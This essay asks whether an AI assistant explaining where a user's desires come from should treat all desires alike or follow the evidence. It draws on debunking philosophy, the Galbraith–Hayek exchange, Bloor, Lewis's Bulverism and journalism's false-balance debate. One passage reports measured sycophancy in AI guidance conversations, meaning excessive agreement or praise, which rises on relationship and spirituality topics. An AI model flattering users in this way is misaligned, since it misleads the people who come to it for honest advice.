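# Even-handedness and false balance when an AI explains where desires come from

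## What an assistant does when it explains a desire

Upbringing, advertising, friends, evolution and drugs all help cause a person's desires, and explaining those causes can change how the person regards the desires. Philosophers have long asked when it should. The question now matters in practice to companies that build AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people bring these programs their personal decisions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An assistant giving such advice can choose whether to explain where a desire came from. The dispute is over whether it should offer these explanations evenly, or more readily where the evidence for them is stronger.

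### Four desires

Suppose four people tell an assistant what they want. A man who smokes wants to try nicotine pouches, small sachets that release nicotine in the mouth. A woman with two children wants a third. A recent graduate wants to enter a monastery, and a student wants to become extremely rich. An *origin story* is an account of what caused a person to have a desire, whether true or false, flattering or not. All four desires have plausible origin stories, and each story can be told in a way that supports the desire or undermines it.

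*Oral nicotine pouches and public health* (Travis, Warner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 recent studies. American adults who had been exposed to pouch marketing, discounts or coupons were more likely to use the product, and some manufacturers add more flavouring to the stronger pouches, probably to make the nicotine easier to take. These findings support the explanation that the man wants pouches because a company worked to make him want them. ACS CAN (2026), the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, gave a similar explanation on 30 June 2026, when it accused the tobacco industry of targeting a new generation. It was objecting to that day's decision by the American regulator, the FDA (2026), to let the maker of ZYN, the best-selling brand in the United States, advertise 20 of its pouches as less risky than cigarettes. That decision supports a kinder explanation, that the man has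 smoked for years, worries about his lungs, and wants pouches because he wants to stop smoking. Both explanations may be true of him. The kinder one applies only if he already smokes (the FDA adds that people who do not use tobacco should not start), and pouches may not be enough to make him stop. In one small eight-week trial that Travis and colleagues describe, smokers who received pouches cut their cigarettes by nearly half, but only one of them switched completely.

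The woman's wish for a third child may go back to her own childhood. People tend to recreate the size of family they grew up in, a pattern that *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* traces through decades of sociology. In a Chinese sample, *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission* reports that each additional sibling was associated with an ideal family size about 0.13 children larger. Friends may also influence her. *Third-child fertility intentions and influencing factors among female workers* surveyed 1,358 women in Shandong, of whom 140 intended to have a third child, and 55% of those 140 gave as a reason that most of their friends and colleagues had three or more children. An assistant could tell her that she is repeating her parents' pattern and copying her friends. It could equally tell her that she knows from experience what a house full of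 siblings is like and wants it because she liked it. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* gives the second explanation some support, noting that the link between generations is stronger among people who were more satisfied with the family they grew up in.

There is an evolutionary explanation for monasteries. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy mainly in monogamous ones where wealth passes down the generations. They explain that siblings compete for what their parents can give, and a family may gain when one child leaves the competition. An unsympathetic account would describe the graduate's calling as left over from an arrangement for keeping farms undivided, while a sympathetic one would describe the monastery as an institution that lasted because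 it met a real need. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, discusses arguments that defend a practice by showing that it began as an apt response to people's circumstances, along with the standard objection that the circumstances may since have changed. They have changed for a graduate with a salary and no family land, but this weakens the unsympathetic account of his calling as well as the sympathetic one.

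Stories about where the student's desire for wealth comes from are easy to make up, but they are guesswork. Schechter's *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* gives examples of desires with suspect origins, including a taste for a brand that comes from clever marketing and basic motives that evolution shaped without regard to whether they are apt. The student's ambition could likewise come from years of advertisements for expensive cars or from a primate's interest in rank. It could also come from a childhood with unpaid bills, in which she learned what money prevents.

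### What makes an explanation debunking

A *debunking explanation* is an account of where a desire came from that gives the person a reason to trust or follow the desire less. A *vindicating explanation* gives a reason to trust or follow it more. The philosopher Schechter says that information debunks a desire when having the information makes the desire less rational to have.

In Schechter's account, information about a desire's origin undermines the desire when it rules out the ways in which the person could have come by a *fitting* one. A fitting desire is roughly a correct one: it coheres with the person's other beliefs and desires, is authentically the person's own, or serves the person's well-being. His stock example is a man who wants to dance like a chicken and learns that a party entertainer hypnotised him into it, a history that suggests no way he could have come by a fitting desire.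 An irrelevant cause is not enough on its own. Schechter was once a little hungry, looked in his fridge and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the state of the bulb, but that doesn't undermine his belief about it.

It follows, as Schechter says, that misleading information debunks a desire just as well as accurate information. If the man has strong evidence that he was hypnotized, he has reason to distrust his desire, even if no hypnosis took place. An assistant that gives a fluent but false account of where a desire came from can therefore take away someone's grounds for a desire that had nothing wrong with it, if that person has good reason to rely on the assistant.

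Schechter also suggests that desiring something for its own sake may be fitting only if the desire is authentically due to the person or "ratified by" them. That comes close to *endorsement*, a person's approval of having a desire. The graduate may fully endorse his wish for the monastery, while the smoker may want nicotine and wish he did not.

Some states cannot be debunked. On Schechter's view, hunger, thirst and headaches are neither rational nor irrational, so learning their causes cannot make them less rational. It is not obvious whether the same is true of a *craving*, a strong urge, often triggered by a cue, that can persist when the person neither enjoys nor endorses its object. *Patterns and characteristics of nicotine pouch use among adults* reports that 363 of 560 pouch users with a history of smoking took their first pouch within half an hour of waking, which looks more like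 appetite than opinion. If a craving resembles hunger, explaining its origin cannot make the urge itself irrational, but it can still give the person a reason not to act on the urge.

### Three layers in one sentence

The assistant might tell the smoker, "That's mostly the marketing, so give it a month before you buy any." This friendly remark combines a causal claim (marketing produced the desire), an evaluative claim (this counts against the desire) and advice (wait).

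Each layer needs its own support. The causal claim is about this man, but studies of marketing exposure are about populations, and he may never have seen an advertisement. The studies' findings are also mixed. In one study that Travis and colleagues reviewed, past exposure to pouch advertising was not associated with greater openness to trying the product among young Australians.

Philosophers have most closely examined the step from cause to verdict. In *Genealogy of Belief*, Srinivasan (2015) describes debunking arguments as moving from a premise about the causal origins of beliefs to a negative conclusion about their standing. Anyone who takes that step without a further premise commits the genetic fallacy, which confuses where something came from with whether it is justified. The same is true of desires. Showing that one wish began with an advertisement and another with a friend's recommendation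 does not establish that the first is a worse guide. There may well be a good reason to think so, but it has to be given separately from the causal claim.

Explaining where a desire came from is even further from advising someone whether to act on it. Even if marketing created the man's desire from nothing, pouches might still be good for him. The FDA holds that quitting tobacco entirely would benefit a smoker most, but that switching completely to authorised pouches may reduce exposure to many harmful chemicals. A desire with good origins can also be unwise to act on, as the woman's wish for a third child may be in a year when she has lost her job.

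In ordinary speech, the evaluation is often in a small word that is easy to miss. "Your wish for a third child comes partly from growing up with four siblings" is a causal claim. Adding "just" before "comes" turns it into a judgment about the wish without any new evidence.

### Raising an origin and answering a question about one

If the graduate asks why he wants to be a monk, the assistant has to discuss causes and decide which ones to give and how confidently. If he asks which monasteries take novices, the assistant would be volunteering any explanation of his desire. The second situation is probably more common. Anthropic's researchers counted conversations as guidance when people asked what they should do, with questions such as "Should I…?", and people who ask such questions are not asking where their desires came from.

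Some people would rather not have an AI explain where their desires come from. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted the decision left to the human, and others worried about bias, which they variously described as left-wing, right-wing or Western. Explaining where a desire comes from need not be an attempt to influence someone, but an unrequested explanation that debunks the desire comes fairly close.

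An assistant can also be slanted in when it chooses to raise a desire's origins, even if everything it says is accurate. It might tell the smoker about marketing and the graduate about land inheritance, but help the student draw up an investment plan and the mother compare larger cars without mentioning where those desires came from. It would then have cast doubt on two desires and assisted two. None of the four people could detect this, because each sees only one conversation, and someone would have to compare many replies to find it.

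In a related comparison, Anthropic used a Claude model to check guidance conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The model checked for things like willingness to push back, not for explanations of where desires come from, so the figures bear on desires only indirectly. Still, they suggest that the same program may push back to quite different degrees when one person wants to become a monk and another wants to become an investor.

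### Equal treatment and an equal standard

"Even-handed" can mean two things. *Equal treatment* means giving every desire the same amount and kind of debunking, whatever the evidence. An *equal standard* means applying the same test of evidence to every desire and accepting that the results will differ. The smoker and the graduate show how different the two approaches can be.

Equal treatment means that if the assistant gives the smoker two sentences about marketing and nicotine dependence, it gives the graduate two sentences about inheritance and sibling rivalry. The assistant would also treat them equally if it explained neither desire.

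To apply an equal standard, an assistant asks the same question about each man, for instance whether good evidence shows that a proposed cause affects people like him. For the smoker, the answer is largely yes. Nicotine causes dependence, and the evidence on marketing, though mixed, concerns individual users and would-be users. The evidence that pouches are less toxic than cigarettes meets the same standard, so an honest reply would include it alongside the causes that cast doubt on his desire.

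The evidence for the monastery story is much weaker. Šaffa and colleagues studied whole societies and assumed competition between siblings without measuring it. They found a firm link between celibacy and monogamy, but the link between celibacy and costly marriage payments was weak across the full sample, with only a 67% probability that it ran in the predicted direction.

Whether celibacy benefits the monk's family is also in dispute. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the 2026 study, found that in a Buddhist population in western China, men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks. *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* (von Pein, Harper and Zietsch, 2023) objected that this gain is too small, because a family with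 one monk and one lay son would get 1.75 times an average man's number of children, while a family with two lay sons would get 2 times that number. It also complained that the public data lacked variables needed to check the results. In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, the original team looked only at 134 firstborn men with exactly one younger brother and still found that those with a monk brother had 1.59 times as many children. They added that younger brothers who did not become monks averaged 0.45 children, against 1.08 for firstborns, so a younger son who takes vows gives up less than the critics supposed. On those numbers, the elder brother's gain of roughly 0.6 of a child would outweigh the younger brother's loss. But the sample includes men born as late as 2000, so some of the younger brothers may have had fewer children because they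 were still young.

Even if the original team were clearly right, their model would not explain the graduate's desire. It applies where parents decide which son becomes a monk, and the graduate is deciding for himself, perhaps to his parents' dismay. An assistant that applied the same standard to both men would therefore tell the smoker a fair amount about where his desire may have come from and would not bring up inheritance with the graduate. If the graduate asked, it would describe the idea as a contested hypothesis about why societies have monasteries.

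An assistant that presented the two stories with the same confidence would show *false balance*, which means treating two claims as similarly well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The usual remedy is *due weight*, which means giving a view attention in proportion to the evidence for it and, on some definitions, to its acceptance. These two measures can differ, since a widely accepted view may be poorly supported.

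### Three positions

One position is that an assistant should treat all desires alike. It should debunk the desires of the smoker, the mother, the graduate and the student to the same degree and in the same way, or not at all, regardless of how good the evidence about each desire is.

Another view is that the assistant should explain where a desire comes from when the evidence is strong, and accept that some desires, with addiction as the standard example, will be debunked more than others.

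The remaining position is that an assistant should explain where a desire came from only when the origin would matter by the person's own standards, for example because he does not endorse the desire.

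## The case for treating all desires alike

The argument for treating desires alike starts from the fact that people acquire nearly all their desires from other people. If that counts against the smoker's desire for nicotine pouches, it should also count against a taste for novels. Around 1960, the economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek disagreed about what one can conclude from the social origin of desires for consumer goods.

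### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists of the time already treated wants alike in a sense, taking them as given without asking where they came from or whether they were worthy. The anniversary edition of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1998) traces the habit to Alfred Marshall, who treated wants as equal for an economist's purposes if they motivated people equally strongly, but only as a starting point. Galbraith complained that his colleagues had never gone further. To them, an economist who called the desire for food more legitimate than the desire for a more expensive car seemed badly trained.

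Galbraith thought this restraint let people go on treating production as urgent however rich a country became. He answered it in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of the same book, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People defend higher production on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person, and not if someone had to contrive it for him.
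3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising.
4. The urgency of those wants therefore cannot justify the production that satisfies them.

John Kenneth Galbraith concluded that a substantial part of what a rich country produces would have no urgency if nobody contrived the demand for it. He remarked that a hungry man does not need an advertising agency to tell him that he is hungry.

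Taken literally, the requirement that a want originate with the person would rule out almost every want, but Galbraith did not apply it that strictly. He conceded that wants may have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and that a society may still do well to satisfy them. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Although these wants come from outside the man, Galbraith said there would be every reason to applaud the effort to find him his shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every shirt stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed fewer demons rather than more shirts.

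Galbraith's narrower complaint is therefore that a producer cannot justify making something by pointing to a want that making it created, because that reasoning is circular.

Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He granted that production shapes wants, and went further than Galbraith by saying that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. He argued that if learning a want from others made it unimportant, then music, painting and literature would be unimportant too. Since they are important, he concluded that being learned does not discredit a want.

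He also used the example to address the charge of circularity, that the process of satisfying a want can create it. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and schools now try to give children a taste for it, sometimes with writers' help. Literature does create the desire it satisfies, but few people fault Jane Austen for that.

Hayek's example of literature refutes Galbraith's conclusion that contrived demand has no value behind it, since a product can create the demand for itself and still be very good. But justifying a product by the demand it created is still circular. Readers who accept the example already believe, for reasons other than sales, that literature is worth having. A publisher who said the world needs more novels because people want them would be defending novels poorly, since novels created that want. A better defence would explain how novels make life better. Galbraith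 is therefore right that created demand isn't evidence of need, but it isn't evidence of worthlessness either, as Hayek shows.

Hayek also argued that no producer can "determine" what a particular customer wants, because producers compete, customers choose among their offers, and friends have more influence than any one seller. David Henderson sides with Hayek in his Econlib entry on Galbraith and cites General Motors as an example. Galbraith had claimed in a later book that the big car makers could decree what shape most people would think a car should have, yet General Motors' share of the American market fell from about 50% to less than half of that by 2005. This is good evidence against the idea that one firm controls its customers. It is weaker evidence against Galbraith's complaint about production as a whole, and Hayek himself allowed that producers' joint efforts help to shape what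 people want. In *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, Dutt (2008) defends Galbraith against the objections that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent and that people may be better off for satisfying created wants. He draws on research into income and happiness, which is the right sort of evidence because it concerns how people fare rather than where their wants began.

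Galbraith's surviving complaint, however, is about an argument sellers make, and an assistant talks to buyers. If advertising produced the demand for nicotine pouches, their maker cannot cite that demand as proof that the pouches meet a need. A smoker may still have an excellent reason to buy them. The exchange supports treating desires alike in one respect. Having learned a desire from other people does not by itself count against it, because people learn nearly all their desires that way.

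One can still object to particular ways of producing a desire. Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, argues that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and removes the possibility of decision. If he is right, coming from an advertisement can discredit a desire in a way that coming from a novel or a friend would not. The objection would be to the manipulation, so an assistant that raised it would need some evidence that this smoker had been manipulated.

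### The same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs

A stricter demand for symmetry comes from the sociology of science. In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, set out four requirements for any sociology of knowledge, quoted in the slides for a university course, *SOCI 325*. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should be impartial, explaining true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. Their explanations should be symmetrical, using the same types of cause for both. And they should be ready to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

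Bloor wanted historians to look for evidence and motives on both sides of a dispute. He opposed the habit, which is easy to fall into, of explaining the winner's belief by evidence and the losers' by motives. For example, a historian might say that Galileo believed in mountains on the moon because he had seen them through a telescope, and that his opponents disbelieved in them because they were loyal to the Church.

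Bloor asked for the same *kinds* of cause, not the same amount of discredit. He drew a comparison with engineers, who explain why some bridges stand as well as why others fall, and who do not criticise a bridge by explaining why it stands. Similarly, an assistant could explain the smoker's desire and the graduate's calling by the same kinds of cause, find that upbringing did a great deal in one case and little in the other, and leave one man with more reason for doubt. Bloor would accept this, but he would object if the assistant attributed the smoker's wish to marketing and the graduate's to long reflection about God without asking whether the smoker had reflected too or whether anyone had recruited the graduate.

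Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought that the sociologists were looking for social causes where none were needed. Rational Realm, a philosophy website, summarises his view as being that standards of rationality explain the internal history of science, while social and political forces explain the external history. If a scientist accepted a theory because the evidence was good, the evidence explains the acceptance, and a sociological explanation is needed only where the scientist's reasons don't account for the belief. Rational beliefs still have causes, since weighing evidence is a cause too.

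One answer to Laudan is that evidence never leaves just one theory logically possible, so something besides reasons must always help settle which theory people accept. Laudan replied in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. A theory may be logically compatible with the evidence even when the evidence gives no good reason to believe it.

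Laudan's principle has some appeal when applied to desires. If the mother says she wants a third child because she loves life with the two she has, and there is a spare bedroom, there seems to be no need to look for the influence of her friends. One objection is that having a good reason for a desire does not show that the reason caused it. She may love her children and also have started thinking about a third on the day her best friend announced one.

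A more serious problem is that someone has to decide whose reasons are sufficient. If an assistant judges investment plans sensible and monasteries strange, it will look for hidden causes of the graduate's desire and take the student at her word, while judging that it has followed the principle exactly. Bloor's impartiality protects against this. But Laudan is right that leaving out a person's reasons can make an explanation false. If the smoker wants pouches because he read about the FDA's decision, it is wrong to attribute his desire to marketing. Bloor's rule can accommodate this point as long as the assistant includes reasons among the possible causes of everyone's desires.

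### Lewis on which question comes first

The writer C. S. Lewis did not want to see more explaining of causes. In an essay of the 1940s he coined the word *Bulverism* for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis named it after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who learned it as a small boy when he heard his mother dismiss his father's remark about triangles with the words "you say that because you are a man".

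Lewis imagines a man who adds up his accounts and believes that he has plenty of money in the bank. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that someone who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by working through the sum, not by studying the man's psychology. If the arithmetic is wrong, it may then be worth asking why he got it wrong.

Lewis supports a symmetry of procedure, which means considering everyone's conclusion on its merits before discussing anyone's psychology. He does not ask for equal explanation afterwards, since he expects psychologists to explain only errors. But he saw the same abuse that Bloor saw. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that Bulverism tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons".

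Lewis's rule needs adapting for desires, because a desire has no sum to work through. The nearest equivalent is to ask how well the desire serves the person. An assistant could ask the student who wants to be extremely rich what she wants the money for, what she would give up to get it, and whether a moderate amount would do. Her answers may show that the plan is poor. If they don't, telling her that her ambition comes from car advertisements treats it as a symptom before anyone has found anything wrong with it.

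Asking whether a desire for a third child or a religious vocation is mistaken may never produce a verdict. Two sensible women in the same circumstances can want families of different sizes without either being mistaken. An assistant that strictly followed Lewis would then not bring up causes unless the person asked, so it would treat people equally by volunteering no debunking explanation to anyone. The rule is less restrictive for someone who already regards his own desire as a problem. When a smoker says that he wants nicotine and wishes he did not, the assistant can explain the cause without dodging the question of whether anything is wrong with the desire.

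### Rochlin's questionnaire and a reversal test

Lewis's rule applies within a single conversation and does not show which people an adviser tends to question about causes. A one-page satire by the psychologist Martin Rochlin, *Heterosexual Questionnaire* (1972), shows this better than most arguments. It puts 22 questions to "self-avowed heterosexuals", beginning with what they think caused their heterosexuality. It then asks whether it might be a phase, whether it stems from a neurotic fear of their own sex, and whether they have considered aversion therapy. Copies carry various dates, and one variant, *Heterosexuality Questionnaire*, is dated January 1977. But *Heterosexual Privilege*, teaching material that includes the questions, reports that Rochlin had used them in lectures since 1972.

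Many of the questions are loaded, but the first, "What do you think caused your heterosexuality?", is fair and presumably has a true answer. It sounds absurd because people so rarely ask it, while doctors and relatives had been asking gay people the equivalent question for years. Asking only one group makes it seem that only that group's desires need explaining.

Vooris (2021), in *When Did You Know You Were Straight?*, describes putting the questions to panels of straight student volunteers. One shrugged and said he just was. Another, raised in a religious household, felt he had had no choice when he was younger, but being straight still felt right to him. A third had always liked boys, though she noted that television had shown her mostly straight couples. The last two answers are origin stories of the same kind that people offer about gay desires. The students often said nobody had asked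 them before. These are a teacher's impressions from her own classes, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure it. Psychologists have since run experiments on whose traits people single out for explanation.

An assistant can turn Rochlin's method into a *reversal test*. Before volunteering an explanation of where someone's desire came from, it considers a person with the opposite desire. It asks whether there is an explanation of the same kind for that person, on evidence at least as good, and whether it would volunteer that explanation too. If the explanation exists but the assistant wouldn't volunteer it, the assistant should volunteer both explanations or neither.

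The assistant is inclined to tell the woman who wants a third child that she is repeating the pattern of her own childhood. The Chinese finding about siblings also applies to the opposite desire, that of a mother of two who wants to stop there. If growing up with four siblings helps explain why one woman wants three children, growing up with one sibling helps just as much to explain why the other wants two. At 0.13 of a child per sibling, the two women would differ by about 0.4 of a child, so family background doesn't explain very much in either case. Yet few people would tell a mother who stops at two that she is only copying her parents. The explanation fails the test, and the assistant should offer it to both women or to neither.

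The explanation about friends is harder to apply to mothers who stop at two, because the Shandong survey's figure on friends came only from women who intended to have a third child. Mothers who stop at two probably have friends who did the same, but that would need separate evidence.

Unequal treatment is harder to defend in the monastery example. The opposite of the graduate's wish to take vows might be a classmate's wish to marry and have children. Evolution can readily explain the classmate's wish, since people who wanted partners and children tended to leave more descendants. This explanation is simpler and less contested than the one about land and inheritance. Even the inheritance explanation applies to the classmate, because a family that gains when one son leaves the competition needs another son to stay, marry and take over the farm. An assistant that explained the monk's calling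 by evolution but only congratulated the classmate on his engagement would be offering the weaker explanation and leaving out the better-supported one.

The test has two limits. Someone has to choose what counts as the opposite desire, and the choice affects the result. The opposite of wanting to be a monk could be wanting to marry, wanting a career in a bank, or wanting to join a different religion. The test also assumes that the two desires do not differ in any way that matters. Rochlin's satire works because his readers come to see no good reason to question one group and not the other. A similar questionnaire for people who do not smoke ("What do you think caused your lack of interest in nicotine?") would not work. Health campaigns may have influenced them, but nothing in their case corresponds to dependence on a drug. When the evidence is one-sided, an assistant can pass the reversal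 test and still debunk one desire more than the other. The test therefore requires an equal standard for both desires, but not the fully equal treatment that its satirical origin might suggest.

### One adviser for millions of people

The arguments so far apply equally to a doctor, a priest or an opinionated relative, but an AI assistant talks to far more people than any of them.

Human advisers have different biases. One may think that monks are running away from life, and another may think the same of bankers. Suppose a thousand advisers each have a bias of random size and direction. The average bias shrinks with the square root of their number, so across all their clients it is about a thirtieth of a typical adviser's. Human advisers share the prejudices of their time, so in practice their biases cancel only partly. If a single adviser serves all those clients, its bias does not cancel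 at all.

A slant too small for any user to notice can reach a lot of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of conversations sought guidance, as in Anthropic's sample, and that one in a thousand of those concerned a religious vocation. Suppose also that in one in twenty of these vocation conversations, the assistant volunteered a debunking explanation that it would not have given to someone planning a wedding. Over a billion conversations, that would happen in 3,000, more than any careers adviser would ever have with people considering a religious vocation.

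In his reply to Galbraith, Hayek thought a seller's influence harmless partly because there were many sellers, and because even a customer who faced only one would soon learn from the example of other people. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity". No AI assistant has that power, and there are several competing assistants. But a person can learn less from the example of friends who have asked the same assistant the same question and received much the same answer.

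The argument from scale is a reason to worry about any slant, but it favours equal treatment in particular because equal treatment is easy to check. An auditor can send an assistant matched requests from would-be monks and would-be bankers and count the debunking explanations in the replies, without knowing anything about the anthropology of celibacy. If the rule is to follow the evidence, the auditor also has to judge the evidence, and may share the assistant's biases. How serious the worry is depends on how large the slant is. Anthropic measured differences in sycophancy between topics, which make a slant plausible but do not show its size.

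### Weak and invented stories

The main objection to equal treatment is that some desires can be explained better than others. If an assistant tells a smoker about nicotine and marketing, equal treatment requires it to tell a student where her ambition comes from too. It has nothing comparable to tell her, so it can only offer a weak explanation or make one up. Journalists have a similar problem when they give two sides equal space regardless of the evidence.

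An invented explanation is harmful because, on Schechter's account, it can debunk a desire as well as a true explanation can. The student could lose confidence in a sound ambition because the assistant was required to supply an explanation. The harm grows with scale, since a rule that requires weak explanations will spread them to everyone who asks for advice. The assistant would also give people false beliefs about themselves, which is a harm even when they carry out their plans.

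A defender of equal treatment might let the assistant say how well supported each explanation is. It would tell the smoker that the evidence for dependence is strong and the student that the story about car advertisements is a guess. This is honest, but it in effect replaces equal treatment with an equal standard. Only the student has reason to discount the explanation, so the two will come away with different amounts of doubt about their desires.

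The other option is never to volunteer an explanation of where a desire comes from, which Lewis's rule already tended toward. Nobody then hears an invented story, and auditing is even simpler. This is much better than the other form of equal treatment, and little is lost for vocations and family size, because the available explanations are weak or apply just as well to the opposite desire. The smoker loses more, because he will not hear what researchers know about marketing and dependence unless he thinks to ask.

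## The case for following the evidence where it is one-sided

An assistant could explain the causes of each desire as far as the evidence allows, even though this means telling the smoker more than the student. The reasons for this come mostly from a debate about journalism, over how a reporter should treat two sides when one has nearly all the evidence.

In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" It invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to oppose Philip Foster, who denied it. Terzian (2025) recounts in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that Read refused to take part and wrote in a newspaper that the science was as settled as the link between smoking and cancer. The station found another opponent for Foster and broadcast the debate. Listeners heard one guest on each side, although 97% of scientists agreed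 by then that climate change was real.

### Two rules that reporters cannot both follow

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2020) traces such cases to a conflict between two rules that journalists have good reason to accept. *Balanced Reporting* requires a reporter to present opposing hypotheses without favouring any of them, while *Reliable Reporting* requires her to present only the most reliably based ones. A reporter covering the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism breaks *Reliable Reporting* if she treats a campaigner and an epidemiologist alike, but she breaks *Balanced Reporting* if she leaves the campaigner out.

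A reporter could give up balance altogether, or put reliability first whenever it conflicts with balance. Gerken rejects both solutions. Scientists expose hypotheses to criticism from many directions, so a reporter who hides all criticism is at odds with the way they work. Reporters are also usually laypeople in the fields they cover and cannot always tell who is right. And shutting people out of a debate that affects their welfare can seem authoritarian.

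Gerken thinks each rule contains a mistake. Balanced Reporting forbids the reporter to favour anyone, so her audience may wrongly think that competing claims are equally well supported. Reliable Reporting bans weakly supported hypotheses. Taken literally, this would stop her from covering a new idea that nobody has tested, or a possible side effect that doctors think unlikely but still want to check.

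He repairs the rules using the fact that scientific support comes in degrees and that scientists can usually say what it consists of. Under his revised rule of reliability, a reporter may mention weaker hypotheses, but she must favour the strongest by indicating what kind of evidence each has and how good it is. His revised rule of balance, which he calls *Epistemically Balanced Reporting*, requires her to present opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the kind and quality of their evidence. The rules no longer conflict, because both allow her to mention the campaigner's claim or leave it out, and both require her to make its weakness clear if she mentions it. A reporter writing about the movement of continents can ignore people who think the earth is flat, but if she brings them up, she has to add that their theory has no scientific support.

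Gerken wants reporters to describe the evidence and not only count the experts who accept it. For example, he prefers telling readers that a randomised trial supports a claim and why such trials are good evidence. He cites a 2019 CNN story about a large study that found no link between MMR and autism. The story explained that Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper started the scare, had altered or misrepresented information about the 12 children he described. It also quoted an expert discussing the 17 earlier studies from seven countries. Readers could see why one side was stronger without relying on a count of experts.

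This suits an assistant that explains desires, because experts have been polled on few questions about where a desire comes from. If the graduate asked about evolution, the assistant could tell him that the evidence comes from comparing whole societies, so it reveals little about why one man wants to take vows.

### What people infer from a balanced report

False balance takes several forms. Rietdijk and Archer (2021), in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, describe reporters who give a dissenting expert as much attention as the scientific consensus. Their example is Lennart Bengtsson, a meteorologist with undisputed credentials who questions the models used by the United Nations' climate panel. Other reporters set a non-expert against an expert. In April 2020 the *Sun* announced that "two experts" would debate when Britain should end its coronavirus lockdown, but only one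 was a professor of international public health, and the other was an editor at an internet magazine.

Rietdijk and Archer describe a form of false balance that they believe is new, in which a reporter responds to scientific evidence with irrelevant information. After a journalist summarised a government report on climate change in 2014, an American television presenter pointed out that a quarter of Americans were sceptical and that the winter had been very cold. They acknowledge that she may only have been inviting a reply. An assistant would make this mistake if it told the smoker that nicotine causes dependence and then added, for balance, that many people enjoy pouches, because their enjoyment isn't evidence about dependence.

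Listeners who are misled in this way may be reasoning well. Terzian gives the example of a newspaper article in which two art historians disagree about whether a painting is genuine. A reader who knows little about art sensibly concludes that the question is open. If the article leaves out that one historian used a method that almost all other art historians reject, the reader will draw the same conclusion for the same reasons, but the conclusion will be wrong.

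Terzian explains this with *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how good the evidence on a question is. The Cambridgeshire debate gave listeners two misleading pieces of it. A respected broadcaster had invited Foster, which suggested that his view was credible, and two apparently credible guests disagreed, which suggested that the research was divided. Listeners who couldn't check independently had good reason to become less certain. Schechter's point that misleading information can debunk a desire has the same structure.

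The damage is hard to repair. Foster's opponent could rebut everything he said, but the invitation would still count in Foster's favour. Terzian therefore places most of the blame on the broadcaster. Even if it did not intend to mislead anyone, it could have foreseen what listeners would conclude, so it was reckless or at least negligent.

Equal treatment can mislead someone even if every sentence is accurate. If the graduate asks only which monasteries take novices and the assistant brings up the inheritance theory of monasteries, he may reasonably assume that the theory is credible and applies to him. Even if the assistant adds that the theory is disputed, the graduate may still wonder why it came up.

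Simion (2016), in *Epistemic Norms and 'He Said/She Said' Reporting*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ordinary rules of conversation. People expect a speaker to be relevant and to say as much as the occasion requires. If a reporter only quotes two politicians who contradict each other, her audience may assume that the quotations help to show who is right and that she could not find out more in the time she had, but often both assumptions are false.

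Simion's main example is Sarah Palin's claim in August 2009 that Barack Obama's health plan would make sick and disabled people appear before a "death panel". The plan contained no such thing, and reporters could have confirmed this by reading it. Yet more than 60% of mainstream American news outlets reported only the claim and the denial. A month later, 30% of poll respondents believed that the legislation would create death panels, and the figure was higher among those who said they were following the debate closely. The coverage may have misled them, but people who already disliked the plan may also have followed the debate more closely.

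She makes an exception for emergencies. If two engineers disagree about whether a busy bridge is about to collapse and the reporter has no time to investigate, she should report what both of them say. An assistant rarely has this excuse, because someone deciding whether to enter a monastery, have a third child or go into finance can wait while it looks up the evidence. If it can't find any, it can say so.

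### How common false balance has been

The best-known measurement comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They took a random sample of 636 from the 3,543 news articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers, among them the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between 1988 and 2002. In the sample, 340 articles discussed whether people were contributing to the warming, and they divided as follows:

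| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Emphasis on doubts about the human contribution | 6.18% |
| Only the human contribution | 5.88% |

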